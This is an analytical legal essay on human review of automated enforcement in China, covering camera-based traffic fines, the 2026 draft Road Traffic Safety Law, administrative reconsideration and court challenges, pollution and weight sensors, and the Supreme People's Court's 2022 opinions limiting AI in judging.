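The summary procedure limits fines to 200 yuan for individuals and 3,000 yuan for organisations. The facts must be beyond dispute (确凿), so a case with a doubtful photograph does not qualify. The 2021 revision, which introduced record review, raised these limits from 50 and 1,000 yuan. It therefore also allowed more penalties to bypass the later human steps, at least in fields whose own statutes did not already set a different limit.

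The two-officer rule is the most awkward one for automated fines. The previous law placed it under the ordinary procedure, but the revision moved it to the general rules, which also apply to the summary procedure. Under Article 52, an officer issuing a summary penalty shows identification, completes a numbered form, signs or seals it, hands it over and reports the decision to the agency. The English text refers to "a law enforcement officer", but the Chinese noun (执法人员) can be singular or plural, so it is unclear from the article whether one officer is enough.

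A driver who pays through the app never meets an officer. Yu argues that this still satisfies the summary procedure, which is essentially about simplicity rather than a roadside meeting. The official app identifies the police, and its screens inform the driver of his rights. His argument works well for the duties to inform and to hear, but less well for the signature. Article 52 requires the officers' signature or seal, which an agency's electronic seal does not provide. Yu himself wants the Road Traffic Safety Law to state that an electronic decision needs neither a signature nor a seal.

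## How officials review camera and sensor records in practice

The traffic police check camera records under the Ministry of Public Security's rules on handling traffic violations, in the version that took effect on 1 May 2020. A person looks at each record before it enters the violations database, but normally decides only whether the record is usable. For most small fines, an officer considers the penalty itself only if the driver objects or goes to a police counter.

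### From capture to payment

Suppose a driver called Sun crosses a solid line at a junction, a violation that carries a fine of 100 yuan. The camera's software detects and records it. Under *GA/T 995-2020*, the ministry's standard for video evidence devices, the clip must last at least five seconds and show the car, its plate, the road markings and the complete violation. The device adds the date, time and place, and its clock may drift by no more than one second a day.

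On some expressways, people also take part in recording violations. Yu Lingyun cites a study in which staff at a monitoring centre could zoom in on a distant car, follow the violation and read the plate.

Reviewers then pick out the usable records, check them against the technical standard and enter them in the database. Article 19 of the 2020 rules makes this manual review compulsory. If Sun's plate is illegible, or the clip does not show his car crossing the line, the reviewer should leave the record out.

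Once the record is in the database, the police must make it available online the same day. Before 2020 they had three days. They must also notify the driver or owner within five days of entering the record. According to the Beijing Traffic Management Bureau's *When can I check traffic violations after being photographed* (2022), drivers there can look up a violation within five days of committing it, so the city's reviewers have at most five days to check each record.

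If Sun accepts the fine, he confirms the violation in the app and pays, and no officer looks at his case again. He can also settle it at any traffic police office in China. Before May 2020, he would have had to go to an office where the violation happened, according to Xinhua's *China to facilitate convenient handling of off-site traffic violations* (2020). If he objects through the website, the app or a police counter, his objection still goes to the police where the violation happened, who must review it promptly and reply.

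| Step | Who acts | What that person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Usually nobody; on some expressways, control-room staff | What the camera films |
| Screening and entry | Officers or auxiliary staff | Whether the record enters the database |
| Objection | Police where the violation happened | Whether the record stands |
| Self-service payment | The driver | Nothing, except by stopping and going to an officer |
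| Handling by an officer | Traffic police | The finding and, if the software allows it, the penalty |

### What the reviewers decide

Auxiliary staff often screen the records. Yu does not think police supervision alone justifies this, and relies on his argument that screening does not change anyone's rights.

Yu also asks whether the police could outsource screening to specialist companies. His argument is relevant here because a company paid for each record it processed would have little reason to spend time on doubtful ones.

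Reviewers apply the same technical standard as the camera's software. They can catch a blurred plate or an incomplete sequence, but the standard does not require them to consider why Sun crossed the line. If the clip happens to show an ambulance behind his car, a careful reviewer might notice it, but one checking only the plate and the road markings might miss it.

Screening can affect the penalty more when several cameras record the same car. A driver who speeds past four cameras could receive one fine or four. In 2005 the ministry's legal office advised police to count each record of a repeated violation separately. In 2013 its traffic bureau told them to treat a continuing violation as one and impose a penalty only for the most serious record. Cameras at separate points cannot show whether the driver slowed down in between, so the two instructions can lead to different results on the same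 evidence.

Yu proposes counting violations by fixed intervals that the police publish in advance. Beijing used three hours for cars that broke its driving restrictions, and he suggests at least 24 hours for illegal parking. Without such a rule, how much the driver pays depends on which of the four records someone chooses to keep.

### The 200-yuan line

Yu accepts the 200-yuan limit on self-service fines because the software cannot weigh the circumstances of a case. He thinks fines below that limit are small enough that drivers will not feel an obvious injustice.

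Penalty points weaken this reasoning. A driver who accumulates 12 points has to attend a course and pass an exam, and Yu considers points harsher than fines. A violation can bring points even when the fine is small enough for self-service, so the 200-yuan limit keeps large fines off the platform but not every serious consequence.

Points also depend on who was driving, which a picture of a number plate does not show. *GA/T 995-2020* recommends that cameras record the driver's face but does not require it. Some owners close to the points limit have paid other people to claim their violations. In response, some police forces stopped giving owners points when they could not identify the driver, which removed the incentive to cheat but also let owners who had committed the violations avoid points.

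An officer who handles a case in person can reach a different result from the one in the notice. In Yifeng, a county in Jiangxi province, the police told a driver by text message and app that he would receive three points for failing to stop at a pedestrian crossing. When he came in to have the case handled, they fined him 150 yuan and gave him no points.

### What happens to an objection

If Sun objects, an officer can accept his explanation that an ambulance forced him across the line. But Shi Lidong, citing a 2021 article that Yu co-wrote with Xie Mingrui, reports that officers rely heavily on the equipment and usually ignore drivers' explanations or examine them only as a formality.

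Yu's reading of court judgments is a little more favourable to the police. When drivers claimed that a traffic light was a different colour or that they had acted in an emergency, the police generally searched their systems to check, without making the driver prove it, but drivers' explanations very rarely succeeded. These judgments cover only people who sued, and the police have good reason to check more carefully when a judge will examine their work. The account Shi cites therefore probably better describes how ordinary objections are handled.

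Delay makes objections harder. Yu cites a 2014 survey in which drivers who heard about a violation sooner remembered it more clearly and had fewer doubts about the evidence. The surrounding footage may also be lost, because the technical standard requires fixed cameras to store at least 720 hours (30 days) of general video, after which they may record over the oldest material. If Sun waits longer than that and nobody has saved a copy, the officer may have only the short clip to review.

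### When the software leaves no choice

Sending a case to an officer helps only if the officer can change the result. In Zhuhai, officers were already handling the cases because the fixed fine of 500 yuan was above the self-service limit, but they could not lower the fine.

Shi argues that officers get stuck in this way because they have to use the software and rarely control it. A 2016 central policy document called for the police to handle every case online unless it involved state secrets. Of the 70 police systems counted in Shenzhen's Futian district, the ministry had built 16, the province 19 and the city 25.

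Some of the faults Shi found would be unlikely in a paper system. Software stopped working and delayed cases, upgrades deleted or altered data, and automatically generated documents had duplicate case numbers or named the wrong police unit. Officers then had to stop work on the case or select an option that did not match the facts.

An office that admits a mistake may be unable to correct it once other systems have copied it. In Zhaotong, Yunnan province, someone had used Wang Li's identity, and the local police wrongly entered Wang in a database of drug users. They later deleted the entry and issued a certificate confirming the mistake. But the data had already spread to other police systems, and officials refused Wang a residence permit and cancelled Wang's driving licence. The local police asked their superiors three times to delete the remaining errors, without success. Court orders have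 not always helped either, as the dispute over inspection certificates showed.

This evidence comes from selected cases, mostly court judgments about the police, and from a count in a single district. It shows that officials sometimes cannot override their software, but not how often. Cases where an officer corrected a mistake would rarely reach court, so Shi's examples probably make the problem look more common than it is.

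There is also a good reason to restrict changes. According to a 2006 study that Yu cites, strict controls on police data stopped officers from removing tickets for friends and contacts. Under ministry rules from 2014, only a system administrator may change or delete case information, and the system must keep the approval papers and a log. An officer who finds a mistake can therefore get it corrected only through an administrator, which may be slow.

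Shi would let front-line officials make the change themselves, as long as they logged it and reported it to the next level up. He would also add an "other" option and a free-text field to the software. When a person and a machine disagreed, the person's decision would take priority, whereas in the past the machine's decision often carried more weight. The official would then have to update every system that had received the old result.

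His plan would make it easier for officials to do favours than it is under the current controls, because nobody would notice a dishonest change unless somebody read the log. But under it, an official could have corrected Wang's record everywhere without waiting for a superior.

In its 2014 guidance on vehicle inspections, the ministry tells testing stations to write their reports by hand if the network or monitoring system fails completely. This provision for human takeover would not help an officer whose system is working normally but produces an unlawful result.

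### Error rates and the Foshan junction

The figures in the technical standard and in Shanghai's evaluation of its traffic cameras do not measure how many records reviewers reject or how many bad ones they let through. Both numbers are needed to judge how much human review achieves.

The standard requires a fixed camera to catch at least 90 per cent of violations by day and 80 per cent by night, unless it sets a different rate for a particular violation. Testers commit each type of violation at least ten times, in clear weather and with clean plates, and count how many the camera catches. This capture rate doesn't measure how many innocent drivers the camera records. The 2012 version of the standard also defined an "effective capture rate" (捕获有效率), which the 2020 version dropped. Its name suggests the share of captured records that were valid, which would be more relevant to the reviewers'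 task.

A small rate of false captures can create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a line illegally in a day and 10,000 others drive past lawfully. A camera that catches 90 per cent of the offenders and wrongly records 1 per cent of the lawful drivers produces 900 correct records and 100 false ones. Reviewers would have to reject a tenth of the records.

Shanghai's processing rate for violations caught on camera does not show how often officials reject records, because the unprocessed share may include both rejected records and cases in which the driver had not yet responded.

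Reviewers can also approve every record correctly and still miss a serious fault in the road. In spring 2021, a junction in Foshan, Guangdong, became notorious after a claim spread online that about 620,000 drivers had broken the rules there. At 200 yuan each, their fines would have totaled 124 million yuan. The figure was not official, and even an accurate count would not be an error rate, since many of those drivers may really have crossed the marked line.

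Someone screening a single clip from such a junction sees a legible plate and a car on the wrong side of a line, and has no reason to reject it. Yu found court cases in which drivers outside Foshan also blamed the road, citing badly placed crossings and unclear lane markings. The regular analysis of penalties that the State Council ordered in November 2021 is better suited to finding such faults.

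### The draft Road Traffic Safety Law

On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, according to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026). It is the first comprehensive revision since the legislature passed the law in 2003. NPC Observer expected the revision to pass after three reviews (*NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026). China had 476 million motor vehicles and 567 million drivers at the end of June 2026 (Xinhua, *道路交通安全法首次系统性“大修”*, 2026), so even small changes to camera enforcement would affect many people.

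Article 119 of the draft repeats the main rules of Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law for traffic cameras, including the ban on unreviewed evidence. It also requires the police to delete duplicate records if cameras caught the same violation more than once or an officer had already dealt with it on the spot, and to correct or withdraw records with other errors. The draft does not define "the same violation", so a driver who speeds past four cameras could still face a dispute over how many fines he owes.

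Like Article 41, the draft gives the police department the duty of review and does not mention a person. The word "manual" would therefore remain only in lower-level rules, and Shi and Yu's disagreement over whether software may do the review would continue. Article 119 sets no deadline for the review, and the five-day period for notifying the owner starts only when the record enters the database.

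The draft would give more protection to drivers who object. The notice would give them 30 days to respond and state their rights to explain themselves and, where the law allows it, to demand a hearing. Under Article 120, they could ask the police to correct or withdraw a record because of a mistake or a good reason such as an emergency. If the police investigated and could not establish a violation, they would have to correct or withdraw the record, which would help owners whose plates someone had copied.

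Under the draft, when a camera recorded an illegally parked car, the police would also first contact the owner and ask for the car to be moved. They could impose a fine only if the driver failed to comply and the car obstructed others. This resembles the early warning message that Yu proposed in 2021, though the draft does not specify whether the message may be sent before anyone has checked the picture.

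Other changes in the draft could reduce human involvement. It raises the limit for penalties that traffic police may impose on the spot from 200 to 500 yuan, and lets a single officer impose them if the driver does not object and the officer records the encounter. Drivers who do not object to a camera violation could also settle it by app, and the draft sets no maximum amount for this. Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) lists convenience for the public among the draft's aims, and drivers with clear cases would not have to visit the police.

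Fines between 200 and 500 yuan would often require judgement, because Article 130 reserves them for serious violations and sets an ordinary range of 50 to 200 yuan. If the ministry extended self-service to these fines, either an official would have to decide whether a violation was serious or the software would have to apply a fixed test. A fixed test could repeat the Zhuhai problem for far more drivers.

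The platform would also need options for lenient treatment. Under Article 127, people who commit minor violations and volunteer for road safety work or training could receive a lower penalty or none. Article 112 still requires an officer's signature or seal and does not include the exemption for electronic decisions that Yu wanted.

Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer of a self-driving car would be responsible for a violation committed while the automated driving function was on, and would have to prove any claim that the function was unrelated to the violation. A reviewer looking at a photograph of a car crossing a line cannot tell whether the function was on, so the police would also need data from the car.

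The draft does not clearly end the dispute over inspection certificates. Article 18 still requires the police to issue a certificate to a car that meets the safety standards, and adds the condition that the car pass an emissions test. Article 22 requires owners and drivers to settle their violations promptly, but does not make this a condition for the certificate. A police force might cite that duty to defend the old software setting, though Article 18 better supports the owner.

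Article 125 lets officers refuse instructions that go beyond the law and report them to their superiors. This could protect an officer who receives an unlawful order from a person, but it would do little for one whose software offers only one amount, because refusing to use the platform would not give the driver a lawful decision.

### Pollution monitors and truck scales

Article 41 covers pollution monitors and truck scales as well as traffic cameras, but reviewers have to check different things. A traffic reviewer can often see the violation in the picture, while someone checking an emissions reading has only a number and must work out whether the factory polluted too much or the monitor was faulty.

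Companies often run their own pollution monitors, whereas drivers have no such role in traffic camera enforcement. Under the environment ministry's 2022 rules, companies mark periods when their equipment was under maintenance or not working normally. Officials then have to judge whether the company marked these periods honestly, as well as whether the readings are accurate. A company could use false marks to hide pollution, but it could also be punished for a broken sensor if officials ignored its marks.

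Environmental officials can also gather more evidence after an alert by visiting the factory and taking samples. This is an advantage over most traffic cases, where the car has gone by the time anyone sees the clip. Yu quotes central guidance from 2018 that promotes automatic monitoring, satellites and drones in environmental enforcement. Officials will therefore have more alerts to follow up, and visiting a factory takes much longer than looking at a photograph.

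Truck scales built into the road weigh vehicles as they pass. The camera's picture identifies the truck but does not prove its weight, so the reviewer depends on the scale's calibration. The reviewer also needs to know what the truck was carrying. Under the draft Road Traffic Safety Law, trucks with oversized loads that cannot be divided come under the separate rules of the Highway Law, so a correct weight could still lead to the wrong penalty if nobody checked the load.

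Both the traffic police and transport departments deal with overloaded trucks. The transport ministry's 2019 procedure rules (the published version was last revised in June 2021) cover inspections, coercive measures and penalties on roads and waterways. They require transport agencies to record the whole enforcement process and have major decisions legally reviewed.

The size of the fines also makes an officer's involvement more likely than in a red-light case. Under the draft, fines for overloaded goods vehicles would start at 500 yuan and reach 5,000 yuan if the truck and its load weigh more than 100 tonnes. A driver with two such violations within 12 months would lose his licence. Nearly all of these penalties would exceed the 500-yuan limit for on-the-spot decisions by traffic police. Transport departments would follow the general limits in the Administrative Penalty Law, so they could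 still use the summary procedure to fine a haulage company up to 3,000 yuan if the facts were beyond dispute.

An officer who handled such a case might still have little choice over the fine. Article 60 of the draft requires the police and transport departments to draw up and publish a single penalty scale for overloaded trucks, which would stop them from punishing the same load differently. However, if software applied the scale without exceptions, the officer could correct the recorded weight but could not depart from the fine set for that weight.

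The draft also requires major freight depots to weigh trucks before they leave and send the data to both authorities. A depot's scale belongs to a business, so it is unclear whether it would have to pass the legal and technical vetting that Article 41 requires for an agency's own equipment. An official would be safer treating the depot's reading as a reason to stop and weigh the truck.

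## Review by courts and reconsideration bodies after the decision

A person who has received a penalty can apply to a higher body for administrative reconsideration or sue the agency, whether or not an official checked the record beforehand. Both routes are open to a driver who settled a camera fine on his phone without dealing with an officer.

### What a reconsideration body can do

The Standing Committee revised the Administrative Reconsideration Law in September 2023, and the current version took effect on 1 January 2024. It sends most complaints about a local agency to the local government, so a city's government usually hears cases against that city's traffic police. A driver has 60 days from learning of the fine to apply, and applying is free. Article 36 requires the reconsideration body to assign staff to each case, so the law clearly provides for human review at this stage. It is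 less certain that the law does so for the review of camera records.

The police must prove that the fine was lawful and appropriate. The driver may read and copy the police's evidence, and if the police submit none in time, Article 70 treats the fine as having no basis. The reconsideration body can also reduce a fine that is lawful but too high.

Courts have less freedom than reconsideration bodies to change a penalty. As Shi points out, a court may do so only if the penalty is clearly inappropriate. Reconsideration would therefore suit drivers like those in Zhuhai who automatically received the maximum fine. The reconsideration decision takes legal effect when the body serves it (Article 75), even if the police platform offers no lower amount.

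Article 32 adds a check for camera fines. The driver may submit his application to the police who fined him, and they must deal with it promptly. If they want to keep the fine, they must pass the application on within five working days. This lets them correct an obvious mistake before anyone else becomes involved.

A driver who applies for reconsideration may not get to speak to an official. In the ordinary procedure, staff must hear the parties in person, online or by phone, and decide within 60 days, or 90 in complicated cases. But if a case involves no more than 3,000 yuan, which covers most camera fines, and the facts seem clear, the body may use a simplified procedure, which takes up to 30 days and can rely on documents alone.

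### Whether a driver must try reconsideration first

Under Article 23, anyone who objects to a penalty decided "on the spot" (当场) must apply for reconsideration before suing. This rule clearly covers a fine that an officer writes at the roadside. It is uncertain whether it covers a camera fine that a driver accepts in an app several days after the violation.

Article 32 suggests that app fines are not on-the-spot penalties, because it mentions penalties decided on the spot "or" based on surveillance records, as if these were different things. This isn't conclusive, because some camera fines exceed 200 yuan and go through the ordinary penalty procedure. The legislature would therefore have needed to mention surveillance records separately even if it considered app fines to be on-the-spot penalties.

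The name of the procedure supports the opposite view. Small camera fines follow the summary procedure, which Yu notes is also called the on-the-spot procedure. But if he is right that the procedure doesn't depend on a roadside meeting, a fine can be "summary" without being "on the spot", and Article 23 would not apply.

The better reading is that the driver may sue without first applying for reconsideration. An app fine is not decided on the spot in the ordinary sense, and a rule that delays access to a court should not extend to doubtful cases. However, there appears to be no reported ruling on the question. Article 23 requires agencies to tell people about the reconsideration requirement when imposing a penalty, so the wording of the electronic decision could influence a court.

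A cautious driver would still apply for reconsideration first, because if he sued and the court held that Article 23 applied, the 60 days for seeking reconsideration might already be over. If he loses in reconsideration, he can normally still go to court within 15 days.

### A driver who paid to get a decision

A Guangzhou reconsideration decision of April 2024 shows why someone might need this kind of review. On 12 March, a driver named Chen received a text message saying that his car had crossed a prohibited road marking four days earlier. He objected through the traffic police app the next day, and the app rejected his objection the same day on the grounds that his reasons did not meet the requirements or did not match the violation.

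Chen said the app gave him no way to discuss this further and did not show which police unit was responsible. He also said he could not reach a person on the hotline. On 21 March he confirmed the violation and paid 200 yuan to get a penalty decision he could challenge. He also received one penalty point.

The evidence was a video from a member of the public. The ministry's rules require the police to review such videos much as they review camera records. Chen argued that the pictures did not clearly show the colour of his bumper and that the location was wrong. His toll record showed that he had left the expressway at 19:36, five minutes before the violation allegedly took place there.

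The police replied that the violation had happened on a ramp about a kilometre beyond the toll station, and that data from roadside checkpoints matched Chen's route. The city government accepted this and upheld the fine, but Chen did receive a specific answer to his point about the toll record, which the app had not given him.

The city dealt less convincingly with Chen's complaint about the procedure. It found nothing improper in the system generating the penalty after Chen confirmed the violation online. But Chen had confirmed it only after the app rejected his objection, and the city did not discuss that rejection or his failure to reach a person.

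It is also unclear when the police checked the route. They described the check as part of their response to Chen's application, but the city wrote that they had made it before entering the violation in the database. If the police were right, the most persuasive evidence against Chen came from a check that nobody would have made if he had paid the fine.

An applicant also has to name the right agency. In December 2024, Beijing's city government refused an application against the city's traffic management bureau because a brigade in Chaoyang district had imposed the penalty, and the district government was responsible for such cases. Article 22 requires an agency that delivers a decision online to provide an online channel for reconsideration. A link with the right police unit and government already filled in would prevent this mistake.

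### When a case can go to court

Yu's survey of court cases covers judgments from a legal database and disputes he encountered in his work. It dates from before Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law took effect, but it is still the best account of how courts treat camera fines.

Courts generally refuse to hear a case if the driver prints out a violation record from the platform and sues before the police impose a penalty. They reason that the record is only a preparatory step and does not yet affect his rights. In a case from Dongying, Shandong province, a court applied the same reasoning to the entry of a violation in the police database. A driver therefore cannot sue over the record review alone and must wait for the fine, even if he can see that the reviewer approved a bad photograph.

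Drivers who pay a fine can still challenge it. A court in Nanyang, Henan, held that paying is compliance with the decision and does not waive the right to contest it. Some drivers pay quickly because they need their cars inspected, and others, like Chen, because they believe they must pay to get a decision document. In Shenzhen, a 2019 regulation lets drivers pay at a bank without receiving any decision, but gives them 60 days from payment to apply for reconsideration.

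Paying a fine did not prevent reconsideration in Linyi, a city in Shandong, either. The city's government accepted an application from a driver who had paid his fine online six days earlier for allegedly running a red light. The alleged violation took place almost 11 months before he paid, and the police could still submit the recording.

### Fines that no officer signed

Reconsideration bodies and courts disagree about penalty decisions that no officer has signed. One reconsideration body in Yu's survey annulled an unsigned fine because it breached statutory procedure, and ordered the police to decide again. A court in Luohe, Henan, also considered the missing signature unlawful. The Shanghai High People's Court treated it as a minor flaw that did not affect the fine, and a court in Pingxiang, Jiangxi, accepted an electronic seal.

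Yu agrees with the more lenient courts. He compares the electronic decision to an electronic invoice, whose seal and serial number are enough to prove where it came from. The comparison works if the purpose of a signature is to authenticate the document. But a signature also identifies an officer who takes responsibility for the decision, and a police seal does not show that any officer considered the fine.

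### How judges treat the evidence

Courts usually annul a fine if the record does not clearly prove the violation. Yu cites such judgments from Jiangxi, Guangdong and Henan. Courts are less strict about how the police maintain their equipment. A court in Qiqihar held that a valid calibration certificate was enough and that the police did not have to produce maintenance records. In Shanghai, police have supported such certificates with evidence that the device was undamaged and had recorded nothing unusual at about the same time.

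The police still use similar evidence. In 2024, a driver in Sanmenxia, Henan, denied using a phone at the wheel. The police responded with the camera's model number, a test report from a ministry laboratory and an assurance that they had followed the operating procedure. A test report makes a technical fault less likely, but it doesn't show whether the object in the picture is a phone.

Judges do examine drivers' explanations, but these rarely succeed in court. The same is likely true in reconsideration, where many drivers admit the violation and give a reason for it. Two drivers in Linyi said a truck ahead had blocked their view of the traffic light. A driver from Nantong told Shanghai's Putuo district government in 2025 that congestion had kept him on a road after 7 a.m., when a ban on cars from outside the city began. These drivers need a reviewer willing to consider whether the circumstances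 excuse the violation, since a clearer photograph would not help them.

A driver in Guangzhou raised a more fundamental objection in 2024, claiming that someone had faked the recording used against him. He faced a 200-yuan fine and six points for running a red light, and went to the police office to watch the recording. He said the arrow signal was clearly visible in recordings of other cars at the same spot, but not in his. A missing signal is weak evidence of forgery, but it is a good reason to compare the recordings, and a reviewer who sees only one clip cannot do that.

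Parking cases show how courts have adapted the law to cameras. A driver who moves off after a verbal warning is not fined, but a camera cannot give that warning. In 2012, a court in Shanghai's Minhang district held that a roadside sign had the same effect as an order to leave at once, and a city regulation later adopted this view. In 2024, Minhang's district government relied on such a sign when a driver argued that he had never refused to leave.

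One driver had argued in an earlier lawsuit that a general notice cannot replace an order to a particular person. Yu agrees that this substitution reduces drivers' protection. He says judges accept it because they are reluctant to obstruct automated enforcement, so they interpret rules written for human officers loosely enough to uphold the fine.

Judges sometimes recognize these problems. In a case from Baoting, Hainan province, a court acknowledged that the lack of prompt notice had misled two drivers and was one reason they kept speeding. Reconsideration bodies can give much briefer reasons. In another Minhang decision from 2024, the reconsideration body answered a driver's denial that he had parked illegally by stating that the existing evidence proved the violation, without describing what the photographs showed.

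### The He Kai test

In *He Kai v. Traffic Police Detachment of the Huangpu Branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau*, the parties disagreed about how the police technology worked. The Shanghai High People's Court, which heard the appeal under a 2019 case number, could not settle the technical dispute and did not want to rely on expert witnesses. According to Yu, it asked three questions instead:

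- Did the system go through adequate study and testing before the police began using it?
- Does it have an obvious flaw in its logic or science that the police cannot explain?
- Has it led to so many reconsideration applications or lawsuits that people can reasonably doubt it?

A judge without technical training can answer these questions, and the answers would expose a system that the police had never tested or that constantly produced absurd results. But the questions all concern the system as a whole, and a generally reliable camera can still make a mistake in a particular case.

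A camera that misreads one number plate in 5,000, mostly in heavy rain, could still pass the ministry's clear-weather tests. The fault would not be obvious, and the few people affected might never sue. One who did sue could still win by showing that the plate in the photograph was not his, but the He Kai test would not help him.

The number of objections is a particularly poor measure of accuracy for small fines, because many people would rather pay 200 yuan than spend hours on a dispute. As the court worded it, the number also covers only reconsideration and litigation, so it would exclude objections made in the app, like Chen's first one.

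According to Shanghai's evaluation of its 2025 spending on traffic cameras, complaints and suggestions about the cameras on the citizens' hotline fell between 2023 and 2025. This may reflect public confidence, but people may also have stopped calling because it did not help. The evaluation's satisfaction score of 94.32 per cent comes from police officers involved in the project, not drivers.

The He Kai test also does not cover whether a person reviewed the individual record. This omission was less surprising in 2019, before Article 41 existed. A court now has to consider that review separately from the quality of the system.

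Reconsideration bodies may be better equipped than courts for technical disputes. Article 52 of the Reconsideration Law requires them to seek an opinion from a committee that includes experts and scholars when a case is highly technical. They are unlikely to do this often for a 200-yuan fine, but one thorough opinion on a type of camera could help in many later cases.

### Unreviewed records since 2021

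There appears to be no known judgment since July 2021 that excludes a surveillance record because nobody reviewed it. Neither the Supreme People's Court nor the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, seems to have published a "typical case" (典型案例) on this question as a model for lower bodies. Such a judgment may exist, since Chinese courts do not publish all their decisions. But if courts regularly excluded unreviewed records, there would probably be some trace of it.

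One reason may be that drivers rarely ask about the police review. They argue about trucks, signs and traffic lights, and the police can satisfy the reviewing body by stating that they checked the record. A 2024 decision from Linyi mentions in a single clause that the violation entered the database "after examination" (经审查). The clause does not show who examined the record, when, or for how long.

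A driver who asked for evidence of the review would have a strong legal position, because the police bear the burden of proof and the Administrative Penalty Law requires them to document the review. If they could not produce a log entry from before the fine, the reconsideration body would have to decide what kind of defect this was, since Articles 64 and 65 of the Reconsideration Law attach different consequences to different defects.

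| Defect | What happens to the fine | Can the police impose it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear main facts or insufficient evidence | The body annuls it | Not on the same facts and grounds |
| Breach of statutory procedure | The body annulls it | Yes, after following the procedure |
| Slight breach with no real effect on the person's rights | It stands, but the body declares it unlawful | There is no need |

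A missing review belongs in the first category, because Article 41 excludes even a flawless photograph if nobody reviewed it, and a typical camera fine has no other evidence. The police would prefer the last category and could argue that the photograph was perfectly clear, so the missing review made no difference. If that argument succeeded, the police could skip the review, wait to see who complained, and then review only those records before imposing the same fines again.

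### Why nobody seems to have sued over automation

Wang Xixin states that no citizen has sued over automated administrative decision-making. This can be reconciled with the many lawsuits over camera fines, because those drivers challenged the fine, the evidence or the procedure. In none of the cases that Yu and Shi describe did the plaintiff rely on the right to refuse in the PIPL or ask the court to order that a person make the decision.

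Some cases come close to challenging automation as such. Lu Yafang went to court after a police system automatically marked her car for scrapping, and Zhuhai's fixed fines also led to litigation. In a Lanzhou case that Shi cites, the police system cancelled a driving licence without first giving the driver a chance to respond. He Kai disputed the technology itself. Courts have repeatedly had to deal with the output of automated systems, so Wang Xixin's statement is accurate only if a lawsuit "over" automation means one that objects to the use of a machine as such.

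People have good reasons to frame their cases this way. A driver who proves that the photograph shows another car gets his money back. If he instead persuades the court that a person should have made the decision, an officer may impose the same fine. Courts also review decisions that affect someone's rights, and a software setting or database entry often does not count as such a decision. Shi found that when people sued to have old entries removed from police systems, courts often refused to hear the cases, for example on the ground that the entries were internal police matters.

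Shi proposes that the agency that develops and maintains a faulty system should be a defendant. Under this rule, the provincial police would have had to defend the platform they imposed on Zhuhai. If a plaintiff sued only the local police over a fault purely in the software, the judge would advise the plaintiff to change the defendant, and would dismiss the case if the plaintiff refused.

The first part of this proposal would bring the body that can repair the software into court. The dismissal rule is riskier, because a driver cannot tell whether a mistake came from the program or from the officer using it. Letting the court add the other agency itself would be safer. Courts can now change only penalties and miscalculated sums, and Shi also wants them to be able to change any automated decision.

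### How far later review can replace earlier review

Later review does some things better than the record check. Unlike someone who screens photographs, a reconsideration official can read the driver's explanation, compare it with other data and change the amount of the penalty. This may be the first time a person properly considers questions about excuses, notice or the size of the penalty.

Review after the decision is a poor substitute for removing bad records beforehand, because it depends on people complaining. If a badly aligned camera leads to 500 wrongful fines and ten drivers apply for reconsideration, all ten may win, but the other 490 will have paid fines they did not owe. An attentive reviewer could have stopped all 500 fines before they were issued.

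A driver has 60 days to apply for reconsideration, but the police must keep a fixed camera's general footage for only 30 days, so by the time of review only the short clip of the violation may be left. The fine remains enforceable during reconsideration unless the police, the reconsideration body or another rule suspends it.

Some results are also harder to reverse than others. A government can order the police to return 200 yuan, but drivers who won in court in the dispute over inspection certificates did not always get a certificate. Human review after the decision therefore works best when the remedy is returning money, and less well when it requires changing a system that neither the reviewer nor the local police control.

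Article 76 of the Reconsideration Law partly solves this problem. If a reconsideration body finds other unlawful or inappropriate acts while handling a case, it may send the agency a written opinion, and the agency must report within 60 days on how it has corrected those acts. A government that upheld one driver's complaint about the badly aligned camera could use this power to make the police re-examine the other 499 fines.

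## Regulations and official guidance on human control of AI in government and the courts

The clearest Chinese rule that a person must make the decision applies to judges and comes from the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI in the courts (*关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*). The guidance for government agencies is newer and much looser. China has no national AI law that could make either a statutory duty.

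### The 2022 opinions on judicial AI

Principle 5 of the opinions forbids AI from replacing a judge's ruling, however advanced the technology becomes. Courts may use AI output only as a reference in deciding cases and supervising judges' work. Adjudicators must always make the ruling themselves and bear judicial responsibility for it.

This wording avoids the ambiguity in Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which obliges agencies to review camera records but does not specify that a person must do it. A second program could not satisfy principle 5, and neither could a clerk who approved a machine's judgment, because a clerk has no power to judge.

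Users may also choose whether to accept help from AI, and may stop using it at any time. The opinions refer to "all kinds of users" (各类用户), which would cover a judge who prefers to draft alone and a litigant who gives up on a court's advice chatbot. But a litigant does not use the judge's drafting software, so this right does not let her prevent the use of AI in her case. The opinions also don't require the judge to tell her that AI was used.

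*Algorithm Power and Legal Boundaries* (2025) describes *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 American case in which a defendant objected that the judge had consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending by a secret method. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed this, but held that the score alone must not determine the length of a sentence and that judges must give some reasoning when they adopt it. Principle 5 does not require judges to explain how they used a program's output, so a judgment that a judge copied from a program may look the same as one he wrote himself.

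The original document is numbered 法发〔2022〕33号. The prefix 法发 marks it as a policy document rather than a judicial interpretation, which courts apply as law and which has the prefix 法释. The opinions call for ethics committees and for ways to investigate who is responsible when something goes wrong, but they set no penalty for a judge who lets a program decide.

### Judges and their software

The same opinions promote AI at nearly every stage of a case, with targets of a fairly complete system by 2025 and high-level support throughout the process by 2030. Software may suggest evidence, find similar cases, draft documents and issue a warning when a ruling deviates from the usual result. The warning is formally only a reference, but a judge may find it easier to follow the usual result than to explain a departure to superiors.

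Courts already use many such tools. Zheng Xi 郑曦 (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, names systems in Shanghai, Beijing, Jiangsu, Hebei and Chongqing. In September 2024 a district court in Zhuhai launched a platform that runs on the court's own large model. Zheng describes the model as the first that a Chinese grassroots court had developed and trained.

In Zheng's view, the companies that build, maintain and run these systems have become participants in judging, and their part in it should be limited. Zheng attributes their role to the courts' heavy caseloads and the companies' interest in profit. Principle 5 keeps the judge responsible for the ruling, but a judge who reads only the precedents that the software lists first has let the supplier influence the result. Principle 6 helps a little by requiring the systems' data handling and reasoning to be open to examination by the bodies responsible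 for them, though it does not mention the parties to a case.

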